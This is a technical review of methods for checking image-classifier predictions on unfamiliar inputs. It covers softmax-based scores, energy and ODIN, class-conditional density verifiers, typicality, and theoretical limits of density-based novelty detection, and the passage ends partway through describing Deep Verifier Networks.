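# Using class-conditional generative models to verify classifier predictions on unfamiliar inputs

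## The problem and the proposed check

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. An image classifier, for example, gives each photograph one label from a list its developers chose before training, such as "plane", "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled. Their developers usually assume that the inputs the network receives in use come from the same distribution as its training inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption.

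In practice the assumption often fails. People upload selfies to a food classifier, or a car's camera films an object that is not in the training footage. Such inputs are called unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), while inputs from the training distribution are called familiar, or in-distribution. A standard classifier labels both, often with similar confidence. One proposed remedy adds a verifier, a second model of what inputs with a given label look like, and accepts the classifier's label only if the input fits the verifier's model for that label.

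*Deep Verifier Networks* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2019) opens with an example using CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories of animal and vehicle. A network trained on these images was given the logo of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, shrunk to the same size, and labelled it "plane" with high confidence.

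The arithmetic of the last layer explains why some such label had to come out. For an input x the network computes one number per label, the logit fᵢ(x), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i|x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Each result is positive and together they sum to one, so the ten labels take up all the probability and leave none for "none of these". A network could indicate uncertainty by giving each label 10%, but it seldom does. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the exponential grows fast, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability (a lead of 5 makes one label about 148 times as probable as another). When they fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, its average confidence in the digit it chose was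 91%.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because it depends only on the differences between them. With three labels, an input with logits 10, 2 and 2 gives the first label a probability of 99.9%, and so does an input with logits 5, −3 and −3. If the second input's logits are lower because it matches none of the labels well, the probabilities will not show it.

Adding an eleventh label for everything else would require training the network on examples of everything else. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) object in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that there are infinitely many such examples.

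### Scores from the classifier alone

The easiest response is to leave the classifier unchanged, compute a better confidence score from its outputs, and reject any input whose score falls below a threshold. Four such classifier-only scores recur in the literature on verifiers.

The maximum softmax probability, maxᵢ p(i|x), is the probability of the chosen label. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline. The noise experiment shows that this number is misleading if read literally, but correct predictions on familiar inputs still tend to get higher values than mistakes or unfamiliar inputs do, so ranking by it separates the two groups to a useful degree.

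The maximum logit, or MaxLogit, is maxᵢ fᵢ(x), computed without softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, recommend it for classifiers with hundreds of labels. When many labels are similar, such as breeds of dog, softmax divides the probability among them, so an ordinary dog can get a low maximum probability because its breed is hard to identify. This division does not affect the logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that using only the largest logit leaves out the information in the others.

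The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits without normalising them:

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

T is a constant called the temperature. Low energy indicates a familiar input, so in practice the detector applies a threshold to −E(x). At T = 1, −E(x) is about 10 for the first three-label input above and about 5 for the second, although softmax gave the same output for both. Liu and colleagues explain this weakness of softmax with an identity. At T = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals E(x) plus the maximum logit. On familiar inputs the maximum logit tends to be higher and the energy lower, so the two partly cancel. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

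Liu and colleagues go further and describe energy as aligned with the probability density of the inputs, but standard training does not guarantee this. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same amount to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not the loss. Energy may still track density in a given network.

ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, keeps the softmax and changes what goes into it. The first change is to divide every logit by a temperature:

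S(x; T) = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

Training uses T = 1, while ODIN uses values as high as 1,000. With N labels and a very large T, the score is close to (1/N)(1 + g/T), where g is the gap between the top logit and the average logit. High temperature thus undoes the exponential and leaves a nearly linear measure of how far the winner stands above the field. The second change is a small nudge to the input:

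x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the score, and ODIN moves each pixel a tiny step ε in that direction before scoring the image again. The step is much like the one an attacker uses to fool a network, except that it raises confidence instead of lowering it. Liang and colleagues observed that confidence tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them. They chose T and ε using 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar dataset on which they then tested the method. A developer who cannot foresee what unfamiliar inputs will look like has no such images, although Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning set made little difference.

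### Checking the input against the label

All four scores come from a network that learned only to separate the known labels from one another. A pale shape on a plain background might be enough to separate planes from cats and trucks, but a logo can also fit that description. The classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label given the input. Che and colleagues propose a verifier that estimates the reverse, p(x|y), the class-conditional density, which measures how probable the input is among inputs with that label. The procedure has four steps.

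1. Train a generative model of p(x|y) on labelled pairs (x, y), using the true labels.
2. Run the classifier on a new input x and take the label ŷ that it chooses.
3. Compute log p(x|ŷ) with the generative model.
4. Accept the prediction if the result reaches a threshold δ, and reject it otherwise.

Step 3 gives the logo's density among planes. If the generative model has learned what planes look like, that density should be very low.

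No particular log density marks an image as plausible, so the threshold has to come from data. Che and colleagues run the verifier on familiar validation inputs and set the threshold δ so that 95% of them pass. This requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but it means that about one familiar input in twenty will fail. They use a single threshold for all labels, though a separate one for each predicted label would be sensible if some categories generally get lower scores. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which uses a second classifier as the verifier instead of a density model, sets separate thresholds but applies a common one to labels with fewer than 20 calibration inputs.

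Che and colleagues model p(x|y) rather than p(x), the density of inputs regardless of label, for two reasons. First, p(x|y) should be easier to learn, because images of a single class, such as planes, vary less than the whole of CIFAR-10. Second, p(x) does not depend on the label, so it cannot be used to detect when an ordinary image has the wrong label.

A model of p(x|y) can also classify inputs by itself. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y)p(y), and a generative classifier picks the label that maximizes this product. It has to evaluate the density once for every label, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of labels, as *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) notes. A verifier evaluates the density only for the label proposed by the classifier being checked.

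Thresholding a density is an old idea. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) addressed the difficulty industrial users had in showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine service. He identified novel inputs as an important source of error and demonstrated a way to measure novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credit him with first proposing to use a generative model to detect such inputs, with a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood. They report that his model learned four classes of data and successfully flagged a fifth. Each input had 16 numbers, and they suspect that the model succeeded because of this small number of dimensions or because of luck. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and estimating a density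 over that many dimensions takes a deep generative model.

### Generative models, and which of them give a density

A generative model learns from examples to produce new ones. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) divides these models into explicit ones, which define a density, and implicit ones, which define a distribution only through a procedure for drawing samples. Step 3 of the proposed check needs a density or a usable substitute. The formulas below omit the label y. To condition a model on y, developers feed it to the network as an extra input.

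A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which maps an input x to a distribution q(z|x) over short codes z, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an input. Its training maximises a lower bound on the log density:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder can reproduce the input from the encoder's codes. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of those codes is from a fixed reference distribution p(z). A VAE therefore gives a bound on the density, and averaging over many sampled codes can tighten it.

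Normalizing flows and autoregressive models give the density exactly, by routes that *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) sets side by side. A flow learns a reversible map g from images to points of a simple distribution p_Z, such as a Gaussian. The density of an image is the density of its point, corrected for how much the map stretches or squeezes space there:

log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det ∂g(x)/∂x|

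An autoregressive model treats the image as a sequence of pixel values and predicts each one from those before it. The chain rule of probability then gives the density of the whole image as a product, p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A generative adversarial network (GAN) gives no density, meaning that it does not compute how probable a particular image is. Its generator turns random numbers into images. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish those images from real ones, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator mistakes for real. As *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) explains, users then discard the discriminator and draw images from the generator. Che and colleagues rule out GANs for their verifier for lack of a density. A GAN can still be used for a different check, in which it regenerates the input under the predicted label and the verifier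 measures how much the result differs from the original.

To train a diffusion model, the developer adds a known amount of noise to an image and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* describes the density p(x|y) of such a model as intractable, so a lower bound computed from the noise-prediction errors is used instead. The intuition is that the network predicts noise more accurately when given the correct label.

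### Three ways for a prediction to be wrong

None of the classifier's labels is correct for a novel input, so any label it outputs is an error. In an ordinary misclassification, the input is familiar and has a correct label, but the classifier chooses another, such as calling a cat a dog. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person sees hardly any change.

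Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting misclassifications and detecting unfamiliar inputs as related problems, and use the same score for both. Che and colleagues want a single verifier to catch both kinds of failure and adversarial examples as well. Their case is clearest for adversarial examples. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until the classifier outputs "truck", the photograph still looks like a cat, so its density p(x) may remain high, but its density among trucks should be very low. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, describe adversarial examples as a shift in the distribution of the inputs. The two descriptions are compatible if the alteration is too small to noticeably change the p(x) that a given model assigns. Detection then depends on how much the model's density for an input changes with the label.

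Ordinary misclassifications look harder to catch, because many presumably occur when the input resembles the wrong category. A blurred cat that could pass for a dog is fairly probable under the generative model for dogs, and a threshold strict enough to reject it would also reject many real dogs.

### New classes, changed conditions, and distance

Researchers distinguish two ways in which inputs can be unfamiliar: semantic shift, where new classes appear, and covariate shift, where conditions change but the classes stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes. In its driving examples, a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system with no bicycle category, and night is a covariate shift for a system trained on daytime scenes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes covariate shift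 as a change in p(x) that preserves p(y|x), and semantic shift as a change in p(y|x) that leaves p(x) roughly the same. Whether p(x) stays roughly the same under semantic shift is debatable, since Yang and colleagues point out that a change in the mix of labels naturally changes the mix of inputs too. Detectors that use input density rely on this being true.

Whether a detector should reject a familiar object in unfamiliar conditions depends on its purpose. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, includes full-spectrum detection, in which a good system accepts images with corruptions or changes of style, such as a blurry photo of a dog, and rejects only new classes. For the driving system at night, however, engineers may want a warning because the system's accuracy could drop. The distinction matters a good deal for verifiers based on p(x|y)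 because a change in lighting, like a new kind of object, alters the pixels and so possibly the density.

Zhang and colleagues also sort new classes by their distance from the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near group consists of CIFAR-100, which has other categories of everyday object, and Tiny ImageNet, from which they removed 1,203 images that overlapped with CIFAR's categories. The far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same parent collection, so a detector that separates them is unlikely to be relying on differences in how the images were collected or processed. Most earlier tests used far datasets, and some used images with obvious artefacts that made detection trivial. Zhang and colleagues exclude the resized versions of two datasets from the ODIN experiments for this reason.

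### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input a familiarity score, and its error rates depend on the threshold the user chooses. The most common summary of its performance, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

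"Near" and "far" describe the content of the inputs, and the near group is not always harder as measured by AUROC. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 88.0% on the near group and 90.7% on the far group. For CIFAR-100 the order reversed, with 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group.

A second family of measures uses the threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, a true positive rate (TPR) of 95%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector rejects at that threshold. Many papers instead report the false positive rate (FPR), the share it accepts. These figures can look much worse than the same detector's AUROC. In one test by Liang and colleagues, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 95.3% but accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar images.

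Comparisons between papers need to account for which inputs each paper calls positive. Liang and colleagues use the familiar inputs, while Zhang and colleagues use the unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the same under both choices, provided the sign of the score is also reversed. The false positive rate changes meaning. Under Zhang and colleagues' choice, it is the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), another common measure, also depends on the choice, as well as on how many inputs of each kind the test contains.

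AUROC does not show the practical effect of that last dependence. If 100 of every 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a verifier that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and rejects 90% of unfamiliar ones will reject 495 familiar inputs and 90 unfamiliar ones. About 85% of its rejections will therefore be false alarms.

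## Theory: what the density of an input given its label can reveal

A verifier rejects a prediction when p(x|ŷ) is low. That can happen because the input resembles nothing in the training data, or because the classifier chose the wrong label. Bayes' rule splits the score into a part for each cause:

log p(x|y) = log p(x) + [log p(y|x) − log p(y)]

The first part, log p(x), is the input term, which does not depend on the label. The bracket is the label term, which compares the probability of the label given the input with the label's prior probability. It is positive when the input makes the label more probable and negative when the input makes it less probable. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in density.

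The generative model supplies all of these probabilities, including p(y|x). If the classifier under test computed the same p(y|x), the label term would add nothing to the classifier's confidence score. With equally likely labels, the label term would equal the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability plus a constant. A verifier can improve on that score only through the input term, or where its p(y|x) differs from the classifier's.

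With C equally likely labels, p(y) is 1/C and the label term becomes log p(y|x) + log C. Since p(y|x) cannot exceed 1, a correct label raises the score by at most log C, which is 2.3 nats for ten labels and 6.9 for a thousand. The term goes to minus infinity as p(y|x) goes to zero, so a wrong label can lower the score a great deal, but only if the generative model assigns that label a probability extremely close to zero.

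In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) calculate how large a gap in log p(x|y) a confident classification needs. When labels are equally likely, two labels differ in log p(x|y) by the same amount as in log p(y|x). With ten labels, a lead of about 14 nats over every other label is enough to give the correct label a probability of 99.999%. Their figure is about 6, which matches logarithms to base ten. The log-likelihood of an image runs to thousands and varies between images by much more than 14 nats.

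Developers usually fit these models by maximum likelihood, which means raising the average of log p(x, y) over the training pairs. Fetaya and colleagues use the same decomposition to split that average into one part for log p(x) and one for log p(y|x). A model that gives each of the C labels a probability of 1/C, whatever the image, loses only log C nats per image, which is negligible beside what it can gain by predicting pixels better. A confident mistake about the label, however, can lower the log-likelihood by an unlimited amount. Maximum likelihood therefore provides little incentive to learn the labels well and some incentive to avoid confident predictions.

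### A worked example with two classes

Suppose each input is a single number x and there are two equally likely classes. Class A follows N(−2, 1), a bell curve centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and class B follows N(2, 1). The log-odds in favour of B are 4x, so a classifier based on both curves picks B when x is above 0 and gives it a higher probability as x increases. The table shows the score for label B at three values of x.

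| x | p(B\|x) | Input term | Label term | log p(x\|B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −2.92 | 0 | −2.92 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | −1.61 | 0.69 | −0.92 |
| 8 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁴ | −19.61 | 0.69 | −18.92 |

About 95% of class B's inputs lie within 1.96 of its centre, so a log-density threshold of −2.84 accepts 95% of them. The input x = 2 passes easily. At x = 0 the classifier gives both classes equal probability, and the verifier narrowly rejects the input. At x = 8 the verifier rejects it by a wide margin, since p(x|B) is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.4 at the centre of the class. Yet the classifier is more confident in B there than at x = 2, because 8 is much farther from A than from B. The drop in density from x = 2 to x = 8 comes entirely from the input term.

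In this one-dimensional example, p(x|y) also detects wrong labels. Swapping the label of a familiar input lowers log p(x|y) by 8 nats on average, and the score separates correctly labelled inputs from wrongly labelled ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

Images, however, contain a lot of detail that is unrelated to the label. We can imitate this by adding 3,072 numbers to each input, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, each drawn from N(0, 1) regardless of class. These numbers add about −4,359 nats to the log density on average, with a standard deviation of √(3072/2), or about 39 nats. A wrong label still lowers the log density by 8 nats on average, but two correctly labelled inputs now routinely differ by 50 nats. The AUROC for wrong labels drops to about 0.56. Novelty also becomes harder to detect. Inputs with x = 8 score 17.5 nats below the average for familiar inputs, which gives an AUROC of about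 0.62. The verifier here uses the exact densities, so poor estimation does not cause either result.

Comparing the two classes restores the information about the label, because the added numbers have the same density under A and B and so cancel in the log-ratio log p(x|B) − log p(x|A). Scoring each input by the log-ratio of its assigned label to the other one gives an AUROC of about 0.998 for detecting wrong labels. But the whole input term also cancels, which removes all evidence of novelty. At x = 8 the log-ratio is 32 nats in favour of B, four times the average for real members of B, so the verifier accepts the input.

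Fitting this label better than the others is therefore different from fitting any label at all, and p(x|ŷ) mixes the two. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) separates them by assigning a label first and then testing whether the input is an outlier. For Gaussian classes with a common covariance matrix, the outlier test measures the distance from the input to the nearest class centre and sets a limit that at most a chosen share of legitimate inputs, such as 0.5%, will exceed. In the one-dimensional example that limit is 2.8 standard deviations, so the test would accept x = 0, which is ambiguous but not strange, and reject x = 8.

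A class-conditional model is enough to answer both questions without retraining. Summing over the labels gives the input density, p(x) = Σ p(x|y)p(y), which *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) uses as a novelty score for requests to a dialogue system. Dividing p(x|ŷ) by this sum leaves the label term. A verifier could set a separate threshold for each, but it would have to evaluate the density for every label.

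### The case for density as a novelty test

The input term can detect novelty only if unfamiliar inputs have low density. Statistical theory gives a condition under which ranking inputs by density is the best possible method.

Suppose familiar inputs come from a density p_in and unfamiliar ones from a density p_out. A developer who knew both densities could flag x as unfamiliar when the likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) is above a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, no other rule catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) adds that the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the detection and false alarm rates across all thresholds.

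Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask when p_in alone is enough. If unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed over the region where familiar inputs can occur, p_out is a constant c there and the ratio is c/p_in(x). Ranking inputs by low density then gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio, so it is optimal. Bishop had already shown under this assumption that the best accept-or-reject decision is a threshold on the density. Järve and colleagues extend this result from one decision to the whole ranking.

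A uniform distribution of unfamiliar inputs is sufficient but not necessary. The derivation requires only that points with equal familiar density also have equal unfamiliar density, and that the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density falls as the familiar density rises. If familiar inputs follow a Gaussian, unfamiliar inputs from a wider Gaussian with the same centre also meet these conditions.

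The argument applies directly when a verifier must choose between "a member of class ŷ" and "a uniformly distributed input", so p(x|ŷ) is the right score for that choice. It doesn't apply to ordinary misclassifications, because the alternative there is another known class with its own density. By the lemma, the right score is then the ratio of the two classes' densities, which is why the log-ratio did so well on wrong labels in the Gaussian example.

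How realistic the assumption of uniformity is depends on the space. A uniform draw over the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image looks like coloured static. In pixel space, the theorem therefore supports using density to detect static, which few users need, but doesn't establish how well density will work on a logo or a house number. Järve and colleagues suspect that pixels are the wrong space and estimate density on a classifier's internal features.

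### The case against

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that p(x) is the wrong quantity to measure. A user wants to know the probability that x came from a different distribution, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(x|OOD)/p(x). In general, knowing p(x) reveals nothing about this ratio.

Their illustration shows that a better density model is not always a better detector. Familiar inputs come from N(0, 1) and unfamiliar ones from N(2, 1). The likelihood ratio increases with x, so the best detector flags large values of x and achieves an AUROC of about 0.92. A perfect model of the familiar density reaches only about 0.86, because it assigns the same density to −2 and 2, which are both two standard deviations from the centre. Shifting the model's centre to the left, away from the data, improves the AUROC. As the centre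 moves towards minus infinity, the detector approaches the optimum, even though the model becomes an arbitrarily bad description of the familiar inputs.

Every score requires some assumption about what the unfamiliar inputs are like. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, outside degenerate cases, any score computed from single inputs does no better than chance on some unfamiliar distributions. For example, when the score is the density under class B, points at equal distances to the left and right of B's centre get the same score. Unfamiliar inputs that follow only the right half of B's bell curve therefore have the same distribution of scores as real members of B, and the AUROC is 0.5.

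A density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. A reversible change of coordinates raises the density where it squeezes space and lowers it where it stretches space. The correction term in a normalizing flow accounts for this effect. In the Gaussian example, if we recorded x on a scale a billion times coarser around 8, the density p(x|B) at that point would rise from 6 × 10⁻⁹ to about 6. That is well above its value at the centre of the class, even though the input and everything known about it would be the same.

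Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a general objection. They propose that, with unlimited data, whether something counts as an outlier should not depend on the choice of coordinates, and they prove that density tests violate this principle. For any distribution with positive density on a convex region, and practically any continuous positive score assigned to its points, some change of coordinates makes the density equal to that score. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

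They also give an example with ordinary colour values. Nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as odd, but a density test flags only the dark grey. The black shades occupy a thousand times as much of the colour space as the whites, so black and white pixels have the same density.

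These constructions are essentially adversarial, and nobody designs image formats to mislead density models. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that cameras and image software apply transformations that nobody chose with novelty detection in mind.

In a class-conditional verifier, a change of coordinates affects only the input term. The label term is the logarithm of p(x|y)/p(x), and the change multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x) is unaffected for the same reason.

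### How the two positions fit together

The theorem of Järve and colleagues and the objection of Li and colleagues are compatible. Le Lan and Dinh connect the two by describing Bishop's test as a density ratio with a uniform background. A developer who thresholds p(x) is therefore using the likelihood ratio and assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the coordinates the model happens to use. Every density is defined relative to some measure of volume, and changing the coordinates changes that measure. Järve and colleagues call density-based detection space-dependent and show how a simple transformation can reverse the order of two points.

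It is still disputed whether anyone can find coordinates in which the assumption roughly holds. Järve and colleagues hypothesise that a suitable transformation always exists, which is plausible because under weak conditions a reversible map can turn any distribution into a uniform one. But constructing the map would require knowing the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, and a developer who knew that could compute the likelihood ratio directly.

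The alternative is to choose a background explicitly. Le Lan and Dinh list several candidates from earlier work, including the familiar distribution with noise added and the distribution implied by a compression program. Another option is to collect stand-in outliers and train a classifier to separate them from familiar inputs. If both kinds are equally common in training, the classifier's odds estimate the density ratio without a density model. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this method. The choice of stand-ins is an assumption about unfamiliar inputs, but readers can at least inspect it.

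Even with sensible coordinates, a density model may describe the inputs in more detail than the task needs. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common and the model learns the frequency of each breed, it gives a typical dog a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat, so the dog looks more like an outlier. Conditioning on the label does not remove this imbalance, because the density of dogs is still spread over more breeds. A verifier with one threshold for all labels, like that of Che and colleagues, would therefore reject more dogs.

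### Typicality

In high dimensions, samples from a distribution can almost never fall near its densest point. In the Gaussian example, the density of the 3,072 added numbers is highest where all of them are zero. A sample's squared distance from that point is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √3072, or 55. Samples practically never fall near the centre because there is so little volume there. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues make the same point in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) with a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, yet samples from the distribution never look like it.

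A verifier that rejects only low densities will accept such an input. The log density at the centre is 1,536 nats, or 39 standard deviations, above that of the average sample. For an input with x = 8 and zeros everywhere else, the log density is only 18 nats below the value at the centre under label B and 50 below it under label A, so the input passes easily under either label.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) states the general rule. If inputs come from a distribution Q and the model's distribution is P, the average log density that the model assigns them is

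−KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q)

The first term penalises the mismatch between Q and P. The second, H(Q), is the entropy of Q, which measures how spread out the inputs are. When unfamiliar inputs vary much less than the training data, their low entropy can outweigh the mismatch penalty and give them a higher average score than familiar inputs, even under a perfect model.

Nalisnick and colleagues respond by testing for typicality. For a single input, the typical set contains the points whose log density is close to the average:

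|−log p(x) − H(p)| ≤ ε

Inputs fail this test if their density is either too high or too low. The test estimates the entropy from the training data and sets ε by resampling validation inputs. A verifier checks one input at a time, but the test averages over a batch, and Morningstar and colleagues report that it performs noticeably worse as the batch shrinks to one. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) likewise concluded that typicality had not yet worked for single inputs from general distributions. Morningstar and colleagues try to solve this problem by computing several statistics for each input and flagging inputs whose values are rare in the training data.

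In the Gaussian example, a typicality test would reject the all-zeros input. It would not help detect wrong labels, because an 8-nat loss is still just as hard to notice against a spread of 39 nats.

Like density, typicality depends on arbitrary choices. Li and colleagues observe that the origin is atypical of a high-dimensional Gaussian when judged by its distance from the centre, but typical when judged by the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for most samples. A point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 is at the typical distance from the centre, but its average is 55 standard deviations from zero. Le Lan and Dinh note that every point is equally typical in coordinates that make the familiar distribution uniform.

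Researchers disagree about whether typicality explains the behaviour of real image models. Models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues conjecture that house numbers lie in a dense but atypical region. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead attribute the result to errors in the models. They argue that we would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples, so the true density of house numbers under that distribution should be zero. A perfect model would then separate the two sets without error. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical of this argument, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the densities of both distributions positive everywhere.

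The noise argument seems weaker than it sounds. With very little noise, the density of CIFAR-10 at a typical house-number image would be positive but extraordinarily small, and a perfect model would still rank the image near the bottom. But nobody can measure the true density of natural images, so it remains unclear whether the problem is estimation error or density itself. Better generative models should make better verifiers if the problem is estimation error, but they may not if it is density itself.

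### A nearly perfect model with undetectable errors

Even a very accurate model of p(x|y) can be vulnerable to attack. An attacker needs an input that the model confidently misclassifies and whose density is high enough to pass the verifier. An accurate model should have very few such inputs. Fetaya and colleagues construct a counterexample in which these inputs are rare, but about half of all inputs are close to one of them.

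The construction uses balls and shells centred on the same point in d dimensions. A small share λ₁ of class 0 inputs lies in the ball of radius 1, and the rest are spread evenly over the thin shell between radii 1 and 1 + Δ. A much smaller share λ₂ of class 1 inputs lies in the same ball, and the rest lie in the shell between radii 2 and 3. The classes are equally likely. The model of class 1 is exact, while the model of class 0 is a uniform distribution over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ.

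This uniform model is almost right in high dimensions, because nearly all the volume of a ball is close to its surface. With d = 200 and Δ = 0.1, the inner ball takes up about five billionths of the larger one's volume, so the model correctly puts almost all of class 0 in the thin shell. Its only error is that it makes class 0 far too rare inside the inner ball.

Let λ₁ be one in ten thousand and λ₂ one in a million. An input in the inner ball then has a 99% probability of belonging to class 0, but the model gives class 1 a probability of about 99.5%. The model is still excellent by any ordinary standard, because the error affects one input in 20,000 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the truth is below 0.001 nats in either direction.

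An attacker takes a class 0 input from the thin shell and moves it inwards by at most 0.1, into the inner ball. Its true class is still 0, and an ideal classifier would predict that confidently, but the model switches to class 1. The density of the input given its predicted label rises by a factor of about 190, so a threshold on p(x|ŷ) offers no protection, and neither does one on p(x). Separate thresholds for each label would not help, because real members of class 1 are spread over such an enormous outer shell that their densities are far lower than the attacked input's.

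Almost every class 0 input is open to this attack, which is why Fetaya and colleagues say in their main text that it affects about half of all inputs. Their formal proof guarantees more than a third. The proof shows that for any nonzero divergence, however small, the construction works in some number of dimensions. If the dimension is fixed, the construction fails for a sufficiently accurate model, but with 3,072 dimensions and Δ = 0.1 the divergence would have to be below roughly 10⁻¹²⁰.

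The result rules out a general guarantee, but it does not establish that real data has this geometry, with one class wrapped tightly around a region where inputs from another class occasionally fall. Fetaya and colleagues ask whether such vulnerability comes from the model or from the data, and use image experiments to see how trained models behave. The proof also concerns inputs that someone has deliberately altered. Only one ordinary input in 20,000 falls in the bad region, and the construction has no bearing on how often the model would accept an object of a new class.

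Finally, the generative model in the construction also does the classifying, whereas Che and colleagues propose using a separate classifier to supply the label. If that classifier correctly labelled the inner ball as class 0, the attack would fail. The density given class 0 is the same in the inner ball as in the shell, so the verifier would accept the correct prediction. An attacker would have to find a small change that fools the classifier and also lands where the density model is wrong, and the theorem does not establish how hard that is.

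## Benchmark evidence: Deep Verifier Networks

Che and colleagues presented the Deep Verifier Network, which is built around a variational autoencoder, at the artificial intelligence conference AAAI in 2021. In their tests, it detected unfamiliar images and adversarial examples better than the leading methods of the time. They report that it needed no examples of either kind for training or for setting the threshold. But several numbers in their tables are inconsistent with one another, which weakens the evidence.

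### The model

The encoder q(z|x) receives only the image, and its codes z are lists of 128 numbers. The decoder p(x|z, y) receives a code and a label. Training raises the usual lower bound for a variational autoencoder, known as the evidence lower bound, with the label added:

log p(x|y) ≥ E[log p(x|z, y)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation is over codes drawn from the encoder, and p(z) is a standard Gaussian. The bound is exact only if the encoder's distribution equals p(z|x, y), the true distribution of codes given the image and the label.

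Che and colleagues train the decoder with a squared-error loss, which amounts to placing a Gaussian with a variance of 1 around its output x̂:

log p(x|z, y) = −½‖x − x̂‖² + constant

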